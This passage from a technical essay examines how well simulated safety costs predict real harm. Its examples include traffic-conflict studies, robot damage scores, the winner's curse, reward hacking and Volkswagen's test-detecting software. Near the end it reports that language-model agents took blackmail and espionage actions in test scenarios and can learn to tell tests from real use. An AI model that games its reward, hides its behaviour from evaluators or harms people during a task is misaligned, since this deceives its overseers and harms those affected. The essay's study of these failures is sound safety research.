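| Rear-end | 53.1 | 94.2% | 25.8 | 67.5% |
| Lane-change | 3.1 | 5.6% | 4.8 | 12.5% |
| Crossing | 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.6 | 19.9% |

A shorter summary, the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, puts the overall ratio at about 20,000 conflicts per crash. The averages in the table would give about 13,000 if the morning rate continued day and night. On the same assumption, the ratio was about 18,000 conflicts per crash for rear-end crashes but only about 100 for crossing crashes. A new layout that removed 100 rear-end conflicts and added one crossing conflict would therefore look much safer by the total count, but at these ratios it would be expected to have slightly more crashes. Crossing crashes also tend to be more dangerous than rear-end crashes.

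The ratio for crossing conflicts is unreliable, however, because the researchers added rules that made simulated drivers give way more often. At one intersection, 16 of these rules cut crossing conflicts from 22 to 4. The software also discarded a conflict if the second vehicle took more than five seconds to reach the point where the two vehicles' paths crossed. That probably removed some dangerous encounters, such as when a driver starts to turn, brakes hard and then waits.

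### Why traffic volume predicted crashes better

The researchers also predicted crashes without a simulation, using the average daily traffic on the two roads at each intersection. This model had an R-squared of 0.68, against 0.41 for simulated conflicts. Traffic volume also ranked the intersections better. Its rank correlation with crashes was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for conflicts.

Busy intersections have more conflicts and more crashes, so the two would correlate even if the simulation captured nothing about what makes one layout more dangerous than another. Traffic volume alone predicted the number of simulated conflicts with an R-squared of 0.75. Of the 83 intersections, 20 had unusually many crashes for their traffic and 12 had unusually many conflicts, but only one was in both groups. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about three. When all 83 were ranked by how far they exceeded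 the expected number of crashes, and again by how far they exceeded the expected number of conflicts, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero.

The comparison somewhat favored the rival model, which used traffic from the whole day, while the simulator used only morning traffic. The Federal Highway Administration also warns that its method of identifying unusual intersections was not well suited to the task, because the expected numbers of crashes and conflicts rose with traffic in different ways. An R-squared of 0.41 is respectable for this kind of work, because earlier models based on traffic volume achieved between 0.25 and 0.41 at other groups of urban intersections.

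Even so, the result matters for anyone who uses conflicts to choose a design. An engineer choosing between two layouts for the same intersection expects the same traffic with either, so the correlation due to traffic volume doesn't help with the choice. The simulator is useful only if it detects differences that volume does not explain, and this study found no good evidence that it does. In drug-trial terms, the 83 intersections show an association between individuals, but not what happens to crashes when a new design reduces conflicts at one intersection.

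Robot developers can run the same check on a safety cost. Damage in customers' homes will probably rise with the hours a robot runs and the number of objects it handles. If those two numbers predict damage better than the simulated cost does, a correlation between simulated cost and damage is weak evidence that the simulator can identify the safer policy.

### Fewer conflicts at higher speed

The Federal Highway Administration also compared 11 pairs of road designs in simulation. Typically, one design had more conflicts and the other had more severe ones, so it was unclear which was safer. In one pair, the new design replaced left turns at an intersection with U-turns further along the road. In heavy traffic, this reduced conflicts by 13%, from 115.6 to 100.1 an hour. But if the conflicts had ended in crashes, the average change in a vehicle's speed would have been 23% larger with the new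 design.

If harm is proportional to that change in speed, the new design is about 7% worse overall. If harm grows with its square, as kinetic energy does, it is about 32% worse. Both figures treat every conflict as an average one. Either weighting reverses the ranking, perhaps wrongly, since traffic engineers generally expect these U-turns to improve safety. A weighted cost also depends on the simulator getting the speeds right, which is harder than getting the number of conflicts right. The researchers recommended developing a single safety index combining the frequency, type and severity of conflicts.

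### Simulated drivers that never crash

Real drivers crash when they look away, misjudge a gap or run a red light. The usual driver models leave out such mistakes, because engineers designed them to reproduce traffic flow, with rules that keep each car a safe distance from the next. The number of simulated close calls then depends largely on how the programmer wrote those rules, and is a poor guide to how often a real driver would break them.

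Some simulated conflicts are software faults. In all four simulators that the Federal Highway Administration tested, cars sometimes drove through each other. The researchers excluded these "crashes" from the comparison with insurance records. They also made drivers wait for a five-second gap in traffic before turning, instead of four seconds. This extra caution should have reduced conflicts, but they fell at only 37% of the intersections, partly because longer queues led other cars to change lanes abruptly.

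The choice of simulator affected the count even more. For the same Atlanta intersection during the same morning hour, the Federal Highway Administration counted 85 conflicts in VISSIM, 271 in AIMSUN, 427 in Paramics and 2,178 in TEXAS. A ratio of conflicts to crashes estimated with one simulator therefore doesn't carry over to another.

Driver models that learn from recordings of real traffic may do better. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested one such model, trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries, at five intersections in Leeds, England. They compared it with a standard rule-based model that they had not adjusted to local traffic.

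To get from conflicts to crashes, they used extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the closest near misses and extends it to a time to collision of zero. If the curve includes only near misses with a time to collision below $h$ seconds, the estimated probability that one of them is a crash is

$$R = \left(1 + \frac{\xi h}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the curve and $\xi$ its shape. When $\xi$ is negative, the curve stops $\sigma/|\xi|$ seconds beyond the threshold. If that is less than $h$, it stops before the cars touch, and the model predicts that crashes never happen.

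A small change in the fit can therefore greatly change the predicted number of crashes. At one intersection, $h$ was 1.40, $\sigma$ was 0.40 and $\xi$ was −0.28. The curve stopped at 1.43 seconds, just far enough to include a crash. With $\xi = -0.29$, it would have stopped at 1.38 seconds and predicted no crashes. With $\xi = -0.20$, it would have predicted that about one in 400 of these near misses would be a crash.

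The rule-based drivers never crashed, and their near misses gave no usable predictions. At four intersections the fitted curve was invalid, and at the fifth it predicted practically no crashes. A second rule-based model did no better. With the learned drivers, Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to each of five one-hour runs and averaged the predictions. The average fell within the 95% confidence interval for the actual crash rate at all five intersections. When they pooled the near misses from all the runs before fitting the curve, the prediction fell within the interval at only three intersections.

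Five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the intersections had only 17 crashes among them in three years and the confidence intervals are therefore wide. Predicting 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have succeeded at all five. But the learned model gave its highest prediction to the intersection with the most crashes, which a constant prediction cannot do.

Counting the learned drivers' own crashes was far less accurate. In five simulated hours, they crashed once at one intersection and 27 times at another. That scales up to 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year, compared with real rates of 0.67 and 2.67. They did not crash at the other three intersections. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain many near misses but very few crashes, so the model had little data on how people crash. A robot simulator trained on ordinary household footage would probably model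 serious accidents poorly for the same reason.

### Calibration, and conflicts in real traffic

Engineers often calibrate a simulator by adjusting its driver settings until the simulated traffic behaves like the real traffic at a site. Hong and Abbas (2025), in *Calibrating Driver Aggression Parameters in Microscopic Simulation Using Safety-Surrogate Measures*, review this work and the criticism of it. Several studies found that calibration makes simulated conflicts more accurate. But in one of them, only a few calibrated settings could be transferred from one intersection to another. A Croatian study found that VISSIM's default settings, which came from German traffic, were unsuitable for Croatia. Critics also object that VISSIM's drivers cannot break traffic laws, a limitation that calibration does not remove.

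Hong and Abbas calibrated a simulation of a five-mile road loop in Blacksburg, Virginia. They ran 84 simulations with different combinations of 11 driver settings, fitted a statistical model to the results, and used it to choose settings that would reproduce the number of conflicts in real traffic. The match was close, but with 11 settings and only three types of conflict, many other combinations might have fitted equally well. Because they calibrated to conflicts and not to crashes, their results support only the step from simulated conflicts to real ones.

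Another drawback of calibration, as Liu and colleagues point out, is that it requires recordings from the intersection, which engineers cannot make until the intersection is built. A developer who wants to know whether a robot will be safe in a new kind of home has the same problem.

Studies that observe conflicts in real traffic, without a simulator, come closest to testing the second step alone. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko used such observations to estimate right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. Their estimates fell within the confidence intervals from crash records at seven of the 12. The estimates were imprecise because they relied on only eight hours of observation, which may explain some of the mismatches. But the result suggests that even an accurate count of near misses can be only a rough guide to crashes.

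### OopsieVerse and object health

A simulator can estimate how much damage each contact does instead of counting contacts. OopsieVerse, by Balaji and colleagues, gives the robot and every object a *health* score, which starts at 100 and falls to 0 when the object is destroyed. The software tracks each part of an object separately, and the object's health is that of its most damaged part.

For mechanical damage, the software takes all the contact forces on a part at each time step and splits each one into a component along the direction in which the part is accelerating and a component at right angles to it. The sum of the first components, $F_\parallel$, is large in an impact or a fall. The sum of the second, $F_\perp$, is large when something squeezes or stretches the part without moving it. Forces from opposite sides add up instead of cancelling out, so squeezing an egg registers even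 if the egg stays still. The loss of health in that time step is

$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \, \max\left(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0\right).$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how sensitive the part is to impacts and to steady pressure. $E$ is the load the part can bear without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage grows above that load. A fragile object has a low $E$ and a high $\Lambda$.

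Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, $E$ is 20 newtons and $\Lambda$ is 0.5 points per newton. A graze of 5 newtons that lasts ten steps does no damage, although a simple contact count would add 10. An impact of 120 newtons that lasts one step removes 50 points. A steady squeeze of 30 newtons removes 5 points per step and destroys the object after 20 steps.

Damage from heat and liquid works in a similar way. An object loses health in proportion to how far its temperature is outside its safe range. For liquid, the loss is proportional to the number of simulated droplets touching the object beyond a set limit, which is low for a laptop and high for a waterproof object. OopsieVerse runs in two simulators, but only one of them models heat and liquid.

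Health scores reveal damage that task success rates don't measure. GR00T, a general-purpose robot policy from Nvidia, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of its runs but did so without damage in only 4%.

A health score is still not a measure of harm. An egg and a laptop both lose 100 points when they are destroyed, so a developer who adds up the losses has to weight them by what each object is worth. People also have to set the thresholds and sensitivities for each object by hand. The formula has no term for the length of a time step, so if the simulator takes twice as many steps per second, the same squeeze does twice as much damage unless the developer halves $\Lambda$.

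In the hardware test by Balaji and colleagues, the policy trained on low-damage demonstrations behaved more safely than the other, as mentioned earlier. Its training data excluded every demonstration in which any object's health fell below 95, while the other policy learned from people who could not see the health scores. Each policy made ten attempts at putting a cereal box on a shelf near fragile objects and ten at pouring water near a laptop. These are the results for the two tasks together:

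| Outcome in 20 trials | Trained without health scores | Trained on low-damage demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 70% | 75% |
| Completed it safely | 5% | 65% |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% | 15% |

One policy behaved unsafely in 15 trials and the other in 3, a difference much too large to be plausibly due to chance. The safer policy also completed slightly more tasks, so inaction does not explain its lower count.

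The test supports a ranking of two policies that differed greatly. It does not show that the health scores are accurate, because Balaji and colleagues judged the real outcomes by eye and did not compare simulated health with measured damage. Nobody knows whether an object that loses 60 points in simulation would be more damaged in reality than one that loses 20. Neither task tested heat damage. A laboratory could check the mechanical formula without a robot, for example by squeezing a few dozen eggs progressively harder and recording the force at which each one cracks.

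### Harm that the cost leaves out

Better weights cannot correct for $U$. Like a drug's side effects, $U$ can outweigh the improvement the developer measures. At least three kinds of harm are easy to leave out of a cost.

**Injury to people the simulator leaves out**

The Federal Highway Administration had no pedestrian counts for the 83 intersections, so its researchers left pedestrians out of the simulation. They also excluded pedestrian and cyclist crashes from the insurance records. Even a perfect match between conflicts and crashes would therefore not have shown how dangerous the intersections were for pedestrians. For example, a wider corner that lets cars turn without slowing might prevent rear-end conflicts but make crossing the road more dangerous.

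**Delayed effects.** In OopsieVerse, a load below the threshold $E$ does no damage however often it occurs. Real materials can crack under repeated loads that are each too small to break them. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had weakened their cabins, although the pressure on each flight was well below what the cabin had withstood in tests. A robot that slams a cupboard door slightly too hard every day could loosen the hinges over a year, but the simulated cupboard would lose no health.

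**Changes in how other people behave.** Red-light cameras are meant to prevent right-angle crashes by catching drivers who run the light. A study of seven US jurisdictions found that right-angle crashes fell but rear-end crashes rose, as one would expect if more drivers braked sharply to avoid a fine. Right-angle crashes tend to cause worse injuries, so the cameras still appeared to reduce the total cost of crashes. A simulator in which drivers brake the same way with or without a camera would have missed the increase in rear-end crashes.

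## What optimising against a simulated cost does to its accuracy

A simulated cost can predict harm well across a developer's existing policies and still fail for a policy trained to lower it. Training keeps any change that lowers the simulated cost, whether the change makes the robot safer or exploits an error in the simulator. In Habitat, for example, policies learned to slide along walls. Even choosing the best of many finished policies favours those whose cost the simulator happens to underestimate.

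### The best of 1,000 policies

Suppose each policy's simulated safety score $S$ is its true safety $T$ plus an error $E$ that is unrelated to $T$:

$$S = T + E.$$

Higher values are safer, and $T$ and $E$ are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between $S$ and $T$ is then $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, just enough to count as medium in the reviews of cancer surrogates.

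A developer simulates 1,000 policies and picks the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the chosen policy appears 4.6 units better than the average policy. True safety and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they contribute equally to a high score, and the chosen policy is truly only 2.3 units better.

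The top-scoring policy is still the best choice available, and its real gain is, on average, half the apparent gain. But among the 1% of policies with the highest scores, the score predicts true safety poorly, with a correlation of only 0.30.

In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions in which a jar worth $8.00 sold for $10.01 on average, because the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated its value.

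### Rare, very large errors

Halving the score works because normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. But simulators can have faults that produce very large errors for a few policies. Suppose one policy in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 20 units to its score. A policy with the bug will score highest, although its true safety is no better than average.

| Policies simulated | True gain of the winner, no bug | True gain of the winner, with the bug |
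|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With the bug, a developer who considers ten times as many policies ends up with a less safe one, because the larger group has a 63% chance of including a policy that triggers the bug.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result for scores whose errors are independent of true value. Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, the average true value of options scoring above a threshold falls back towards the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of those options keeps rising.

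Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. A violation count cannot fall below zero, but this bound does not limit how much harm the count can miss. A policy with a real cost of 500 can have a simulated cost of 0.

Errors may also be larger for some policies than for others. For example, a simulator might model slow driving well and fast driving badly, making some fast policies look much safer than they are and others much more dangerous. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* that picking the highest estimate can then be arbitrarily worse than the best selection rule.

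### Training in a sample of simulators

Training is a search over far more than 1,000 policies, and it has the same bias. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the simulation optimisation bias. Suppose a developer trains a policy with network weights $\theta$ in $n$ simulators with randomly chosen physics, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is its average total reward in them. Then

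$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{J}_n(\theta)\big].$$

The left side is the score the developer expects to see after training. The right side is the best average score any policy can achieve over all the simulators in the range. For example, suppose two policies are equally good, and the draw of simulators raises or lowers each one's score by 1, independently and with equal probability. At least one score goes up in three draws out of four, so the better-looking policy scores 0.5 too high on average, even though neither estimate is biased.

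Muratore and colleagues use an estimate of this bias to decide when to stop training. They compare the candidate policy with policies trained specifically for other randomly drawn simulators, and continue training until the gap is small. Policies trained this way worked on two real balancing machines without further training. But the estimate, like SPiDR's penalty, does not measure errors that all the simulators share.

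### A definition of reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on a stand-in objective, or *proxy*, by doing badly on the true one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition in two parts. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as ordinary human driving. A reward $\tilde{R}$ is a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations and actions that occur under $\pi_0$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde{R}$ does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did:

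$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_0, R).$$

The first part excludes measures that were poor from the start, and the second sets a clear threshold for failure. The correlation is measured across different moments under one policy, so it does not show what happens when the policy changes. An individual-level association in a drug trial has a similar limitation.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in several simulators, including three that model real-world decisions. In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence a larger number of human drivers. The true objective is to minimise total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving the two go together. Policies trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving and left the cars on the ramps stuck. In the glucose simulator, a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, and the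 proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. In the pandemic simulator, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The table gives the median true loss over five training runs, so lower is better:

| Simulator | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy, kept close to the reference | Trained on the true objective |
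|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2,280 | 57,380 | 1,150 | 930 |
| Glucose | 72,600 | 599,000 | 47,600 | 43,400 |
| Pandemic | 12.26 | 29.57 | 11.17 | 2.65 |

Optimising the proxy made the true loss 25 times as large in traffic, 8 times as large for glucose and more than twice as large in the pandemic.

### Staying close to the reference policy

The remedy in the fourth column penalises a policy for getting into situations that were rare under the reference policy. The size of the departure is the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. It is 0 if both policies spend their time in the same way, and 1 if the new policy spends all its time in situations that took up half of the reference policy's time. It is infinite if the new policy goes somewhere the reference policy never did. Let $G$ be the new policy's improvement over the reference policy on the true objective, and $\tilde{G}$ its improvement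 on the proxy. Both are discounted averages per time step, and each is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$ With $r = 0.71$, suppose a policy improves the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 1$, the true objective must have improved by at least 0.27 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 2$, the bound is −0.14, and the true objective may have got worse.

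It matters that the penalty applies to situations as well as actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but it can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In both the glucose and pandemic simulators, penalising only differences in actions failed to produce a policy that beat the reference.

Keeping a policy close to an old one can limit how much it improves. In the traffic and glucose tasks, this remedy achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true objective did, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11%. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that did best on the true objective, but a developer who cannot measure harm would have to choose the strength from theory or guesswork.

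The measure of closeness matters too. Many language model developers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises large departures less severely. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no divergence by this measure, yet be no better than the reference policy. It can do this just by making a rare, hugely overrated event slightly more likely.

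### Sudden changes as policies become more capable

The three simulators came from earlier experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The researchers built nine flawed proxies in four environments (the fourth was the Atari game Riverraid) and increased the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, the proxy score generally rose, but for five of the nine proxies the true reward fell.

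In four of those five cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size. Smaller networks controlling a car on an on-ramp merged into traffic and slowed the other drivers a little, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp for good. Tests of the smaller networks would have given no warning of this. Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even after training.

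Some of the Riverraid policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued, so they earned the survival reward without flying. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors performed close to chance, or worse, on at least one of five tests.

Their glucose result was the reverse of the later one. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" objective was the cost of treatment. The larger networks counted as failing because they gave patients more insulin, which kept them safer but made treatment more expensive. The result still shows a gap between two objectives, but few people would call it harm.

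### Safety costs as targets

Limiting the safety cost does not remove the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that only well-specified constraints prevent misbehaviour, and that specifying them is as hard as specifying a good reward. The reward can also make a flaw in the constraint more harmful, because the robot can often finish faster by doing something dangerous that the cost does not count.

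*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this for systems that generate $N$ options, discard those that a safety model rejects and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. The experiments used language models, but the theory also covers a robot that generates whole movements independently and picks one. Suppose that 1% of the movements are unsafe, pass the safety check and have a higher predicted reward than any safe movement. If the robot generates one movement, it has a 1% chance of choosing such a movement. If it generates 100, the chance is at least 63%, and with 500 it is at least 99%. The safety check's error rate on generated movements stays the same, but choosing the highest predicted reward from more movements makes the robot more likely to pick one that the check wrongly passed.

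Staying close to the original distribution also helps here. If 1% of the movements that pass the check are unsafe, and the final choice has a $\chi^2$ divergence of at most 1 from a random pick among them, the chance that it is unsafe is at most 11%, however many movements the robot generates. The penalty limits how much selection amplifies the check's mistakes but doesn't correct them, so the original 1% remains.

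*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, of driving planners trained to improve a widely used score. The score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, but not whether the car is driving in the right direction. In 42 matched pairs of paths, driving an average of 8.8 metres against the flow of traffic changed the score by about 0.00002. Two versions of a planner called ReCogDrive gained points from training on the score but became worse at keeping to the right direction. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both, so training on a score can worsen behaviour that the score leaves out, but does not always do so.

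Penalising a known loophole can stop an agent from exploiting it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a sensor that detects visible dirt. The robot hid dirt under rugs and threw none away. When Osei added a cost for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it, the robot achieved the same sensor score, hid nothing and disposed of two of the four pieces. But this was a toy example with one room layout, and Osei knew what to penalise because he or she had built the loophole, whereas developers must first find theirs.

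### Four levels of pressure

How misleading a cost becomes depends on how the developer uses it. The gains below are for the example with normal errors, and the last column adds the bug that one policy in 1,000 triggers:

| Use of the cost | Policies considered | Apparent gain | True gain | Chance that one of them triggers the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Comparing a few finished policies | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3% |
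| Selecting among many | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% |
| Training | New ones at every step | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | High if small steps lead to it |

Monitoring a simulated cost creates optimisation pressure once someone acts on the result. A developer who keeps adjusting the robot until the cost looks good is selecting for a low simulated cost.

Evidence that a simulated cost is accurate at one level of optimisation does not show that it is accurate at a higher level. If a developer tests 20 ordinary policies in simulation and on hardware, there is a 98% chance that none of them triggers the bug, and the simulator may look excellent. But a developer who uses the same simulator to choose the best of 1,000 policies will probably choose the wrong one. Training is riskier still, because a policy that gains slightly from a fault survives and its successors gain more. A surrogate validated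 for one class of change may therefore fail for another, even if the type of robot and environment stay the same.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that a prediction model can be accurate, well calibrated and stable on existing data and still predict nonexistent gains from an optimised policy. In eleven of the papers it reviewed, researchers tested their model on held-out data but then used the original model's estimates to report how well the optimised policy would do.

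In robotics, *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two learned simulators overestimated success most for the weakest versions of a policy, which made the versions look more alike than they were. The paper's own simulator compared them more accurately, but that result alone does not show that it would stay accurate for a policy trained to do well in it. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) made a learned simulator better at recognising failing actions, but found no statistically clear benefit when a robot used it to choose among several actions.

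*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes a driving planner that was trained to improve the score of its planned paths. In tests where the planner had to react to the results of its own decisions, it succeeded in 82.2% of runs before this training and 78.1% after. When the training simulated the car following each plan, the success rate was 95.2%.

### Held-out simulators

A developer can train a policy in one simulator and test it in another that was not used in training. In the example with 1,000 policies, a second simulator with independent errors would give the winner an average score of 2.3, which is its true score. If the two simulators shared half of their error variance, as two built on the same physics engine might, the second simulator's average score would be 3.4, still well above the true score.

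Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested driving policies that had learned in traffic made up of copies of themselves. The policies caused almost no collisions in that traffic, but roughly ten times as many in traffic that followed a standard rule-based driver model. The rate in the rule-based traffic did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of training. A developer who watched only the training simulator would have concluded that the collision problem was nearly solved.

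Zhu and colleagues changed only how the simulated car carries out its plans. In one version a controller steers the car along the planned path, and in the other the car moves exactly to the planned positions. After optimisation, three of five planners scored higher with the controller but lower without it, while the other two improved in both versions. For Qwen-Drive, one of the three, the number of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 66 to 27 out of 288 with the controller, but rose from 26 to 111 without it.

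These tests are good at exposing policies that depend on one simulator's peculiarities. Passing them is weaker evidence that a policy is safe, because neither study included real driving. A held-out simulator also stops being an independent test once a developer uses it to choose between policies.

### Costs kept out of training

Another check is to measure something that training did not reward, which is how the fall in direction compliance was found. Zhu and colleagues also measured how smoothly successive plans fit together, which the training score left out. Qwen-Drive fell from 0.81 to 0.34 on this measure after training, even though it stayed on the road more often and made better progress.

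Adding a measure to the objective can improve the behaviour it measures. When another system, TOAD, searched for paths using a score that included driving direction, compliance rose slightly. But the measure is then no longer an independent check. A reasonable compromise is to train on the most important costs and keep related ones back for testing. A household robot, for example, might be trained on contact force and tested on its distance from people. This check works only for harms that the second cost can detect.

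### Repeated revalidation

The most direct fix is to test again with real data each time training changes the policy. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies trained against a fixed, learned reward model eventually reached high predicted scores but low actual ones. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a learned simulator has a similar weakness because it fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. The World-VLA-Loop method therefore feeds the new policy's runs back into the simulator. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) does much the same over two rounds, using both the successes and failures of the current policy.

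Until the next update, a developer can limit the damage by keeping simulated runs short. *WoVR* (2026) starts them near the decisive moments of a task, so a learned simulator has less time to drift into false successes that the policy would learn to seek.

Adding new data does not necessarily fix a simulator. In *World Models Dream of Success*, adding recent failures reduced the simulator's excess optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the predicted value of actions that succeeded, so the predictions became more pessimistic in general. After each update, a developer therefore has to check both whether the average prediction is closer to reality and whether the simulator still separates safe policies from unsafe ones.

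## Systems that behave differently when they are tested

When a system detects that it is in a test and acts differently there, the simulated cost may accurately record what it does in simulation without indicating what it does in use. Better physics and fresh data can correct a simulator that is wrong about the world, but they don't help with this problem. Unlike a policy that exploits a simulator's errors during training, a system that detects tests doesn't need a fault in the simulator, only some sign that it is not in ordinary use.

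### Volkswagen's diesel cars

New cars in the United States have to meet limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and asthma. Laboratories test the cars on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds. From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure to detect it. A car on rollers can complete a drive without anyone steering, which hardly ever happens on a road.

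Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls fully on when the car's readings matched a test, and made them less effective in normal driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that roughly 482,000 cars may have been affected in the United States alone.

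The laboratory readings were correct, so a more precise laboratory instrument would not have exposed this. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The results, published the following year, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed on rollers. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit, so neither the instruments nor the roads explained the excess. The two Volkswagens also used different systems to clean their exhaust. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits this work with prompting the regulators' investigation. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding tests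 designed to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

The size of the error depends on how often a system recognises tests and on how much this changes its behaviour. Let $q_{\text{test}}$ be the share of test runs that the system treats as tests, and $q_{\text{use}}$ the share of real runs that it treats as tests. Let $c_1$ be its average cost when it treats a run as a test and $c_0$ its average cost otherwise. If the tasks are the same in both settings, then

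$$C_{\text{use}} - C_{\text{test}} = (q_{\text{test}} - q_{\text{use}})\,(c_0 - c_1).$$

For Volkswagen's software, $q_{\text{test}}$ was close to 1 and $q_{\text{use}}$ was close to 0. A car that emitted exactly the legal limit on rollers and 40 times the limit on the road would have an error of 39 times the limit. If either factor is zero, recognition causes no error. A developer can therefore reduce the error by making tests harder to recognise or by making the system behave the same way whether or not it recognises them.

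### Simulated workplaces for language models

Language models can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers designed to do so. This matters most for *agents*, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. Developers test agents in invented workplaces with made-up colleagues and records because a mistake in a real company would do real damage. In such scenarios, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that leading models took harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage. Claims that a new model is safer than the last one usually rest on tests like these. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), such a claim means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

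Building working software for every tool an agent might use is slow. ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in 2023, used a second language model to simulate the tools. If the agent tries to transfer money, the second model generates a reply like the one a bank's software would give, and the agent continues from there. Another model then grades the whole record on how likely and how severe the harm would have been. Because no money moves, the score depends on whether the simulated replies are realistic and whether the grader assesses their consequences correctly.

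Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would also be failures in the real world. Like the staged hazards in the Veo study, this review checked for false alarms. It could not show how many real failures the simulated tools did not trigger. The reviewers also had no record of the same agents using real accounts, so they were judging only whether the failures were plausible.

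### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has such records for its chatbot, ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used them to compare simulated and real rates of misbehaviour. They took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, the same grader counted them in its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

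Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with robot scores pooled over easy and hard tasks, this figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, so a forecast could reach a high correlation without detecting any difference between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model's rates was about as accurate overall as the simulation, which did better in only 11 of 20 categories.

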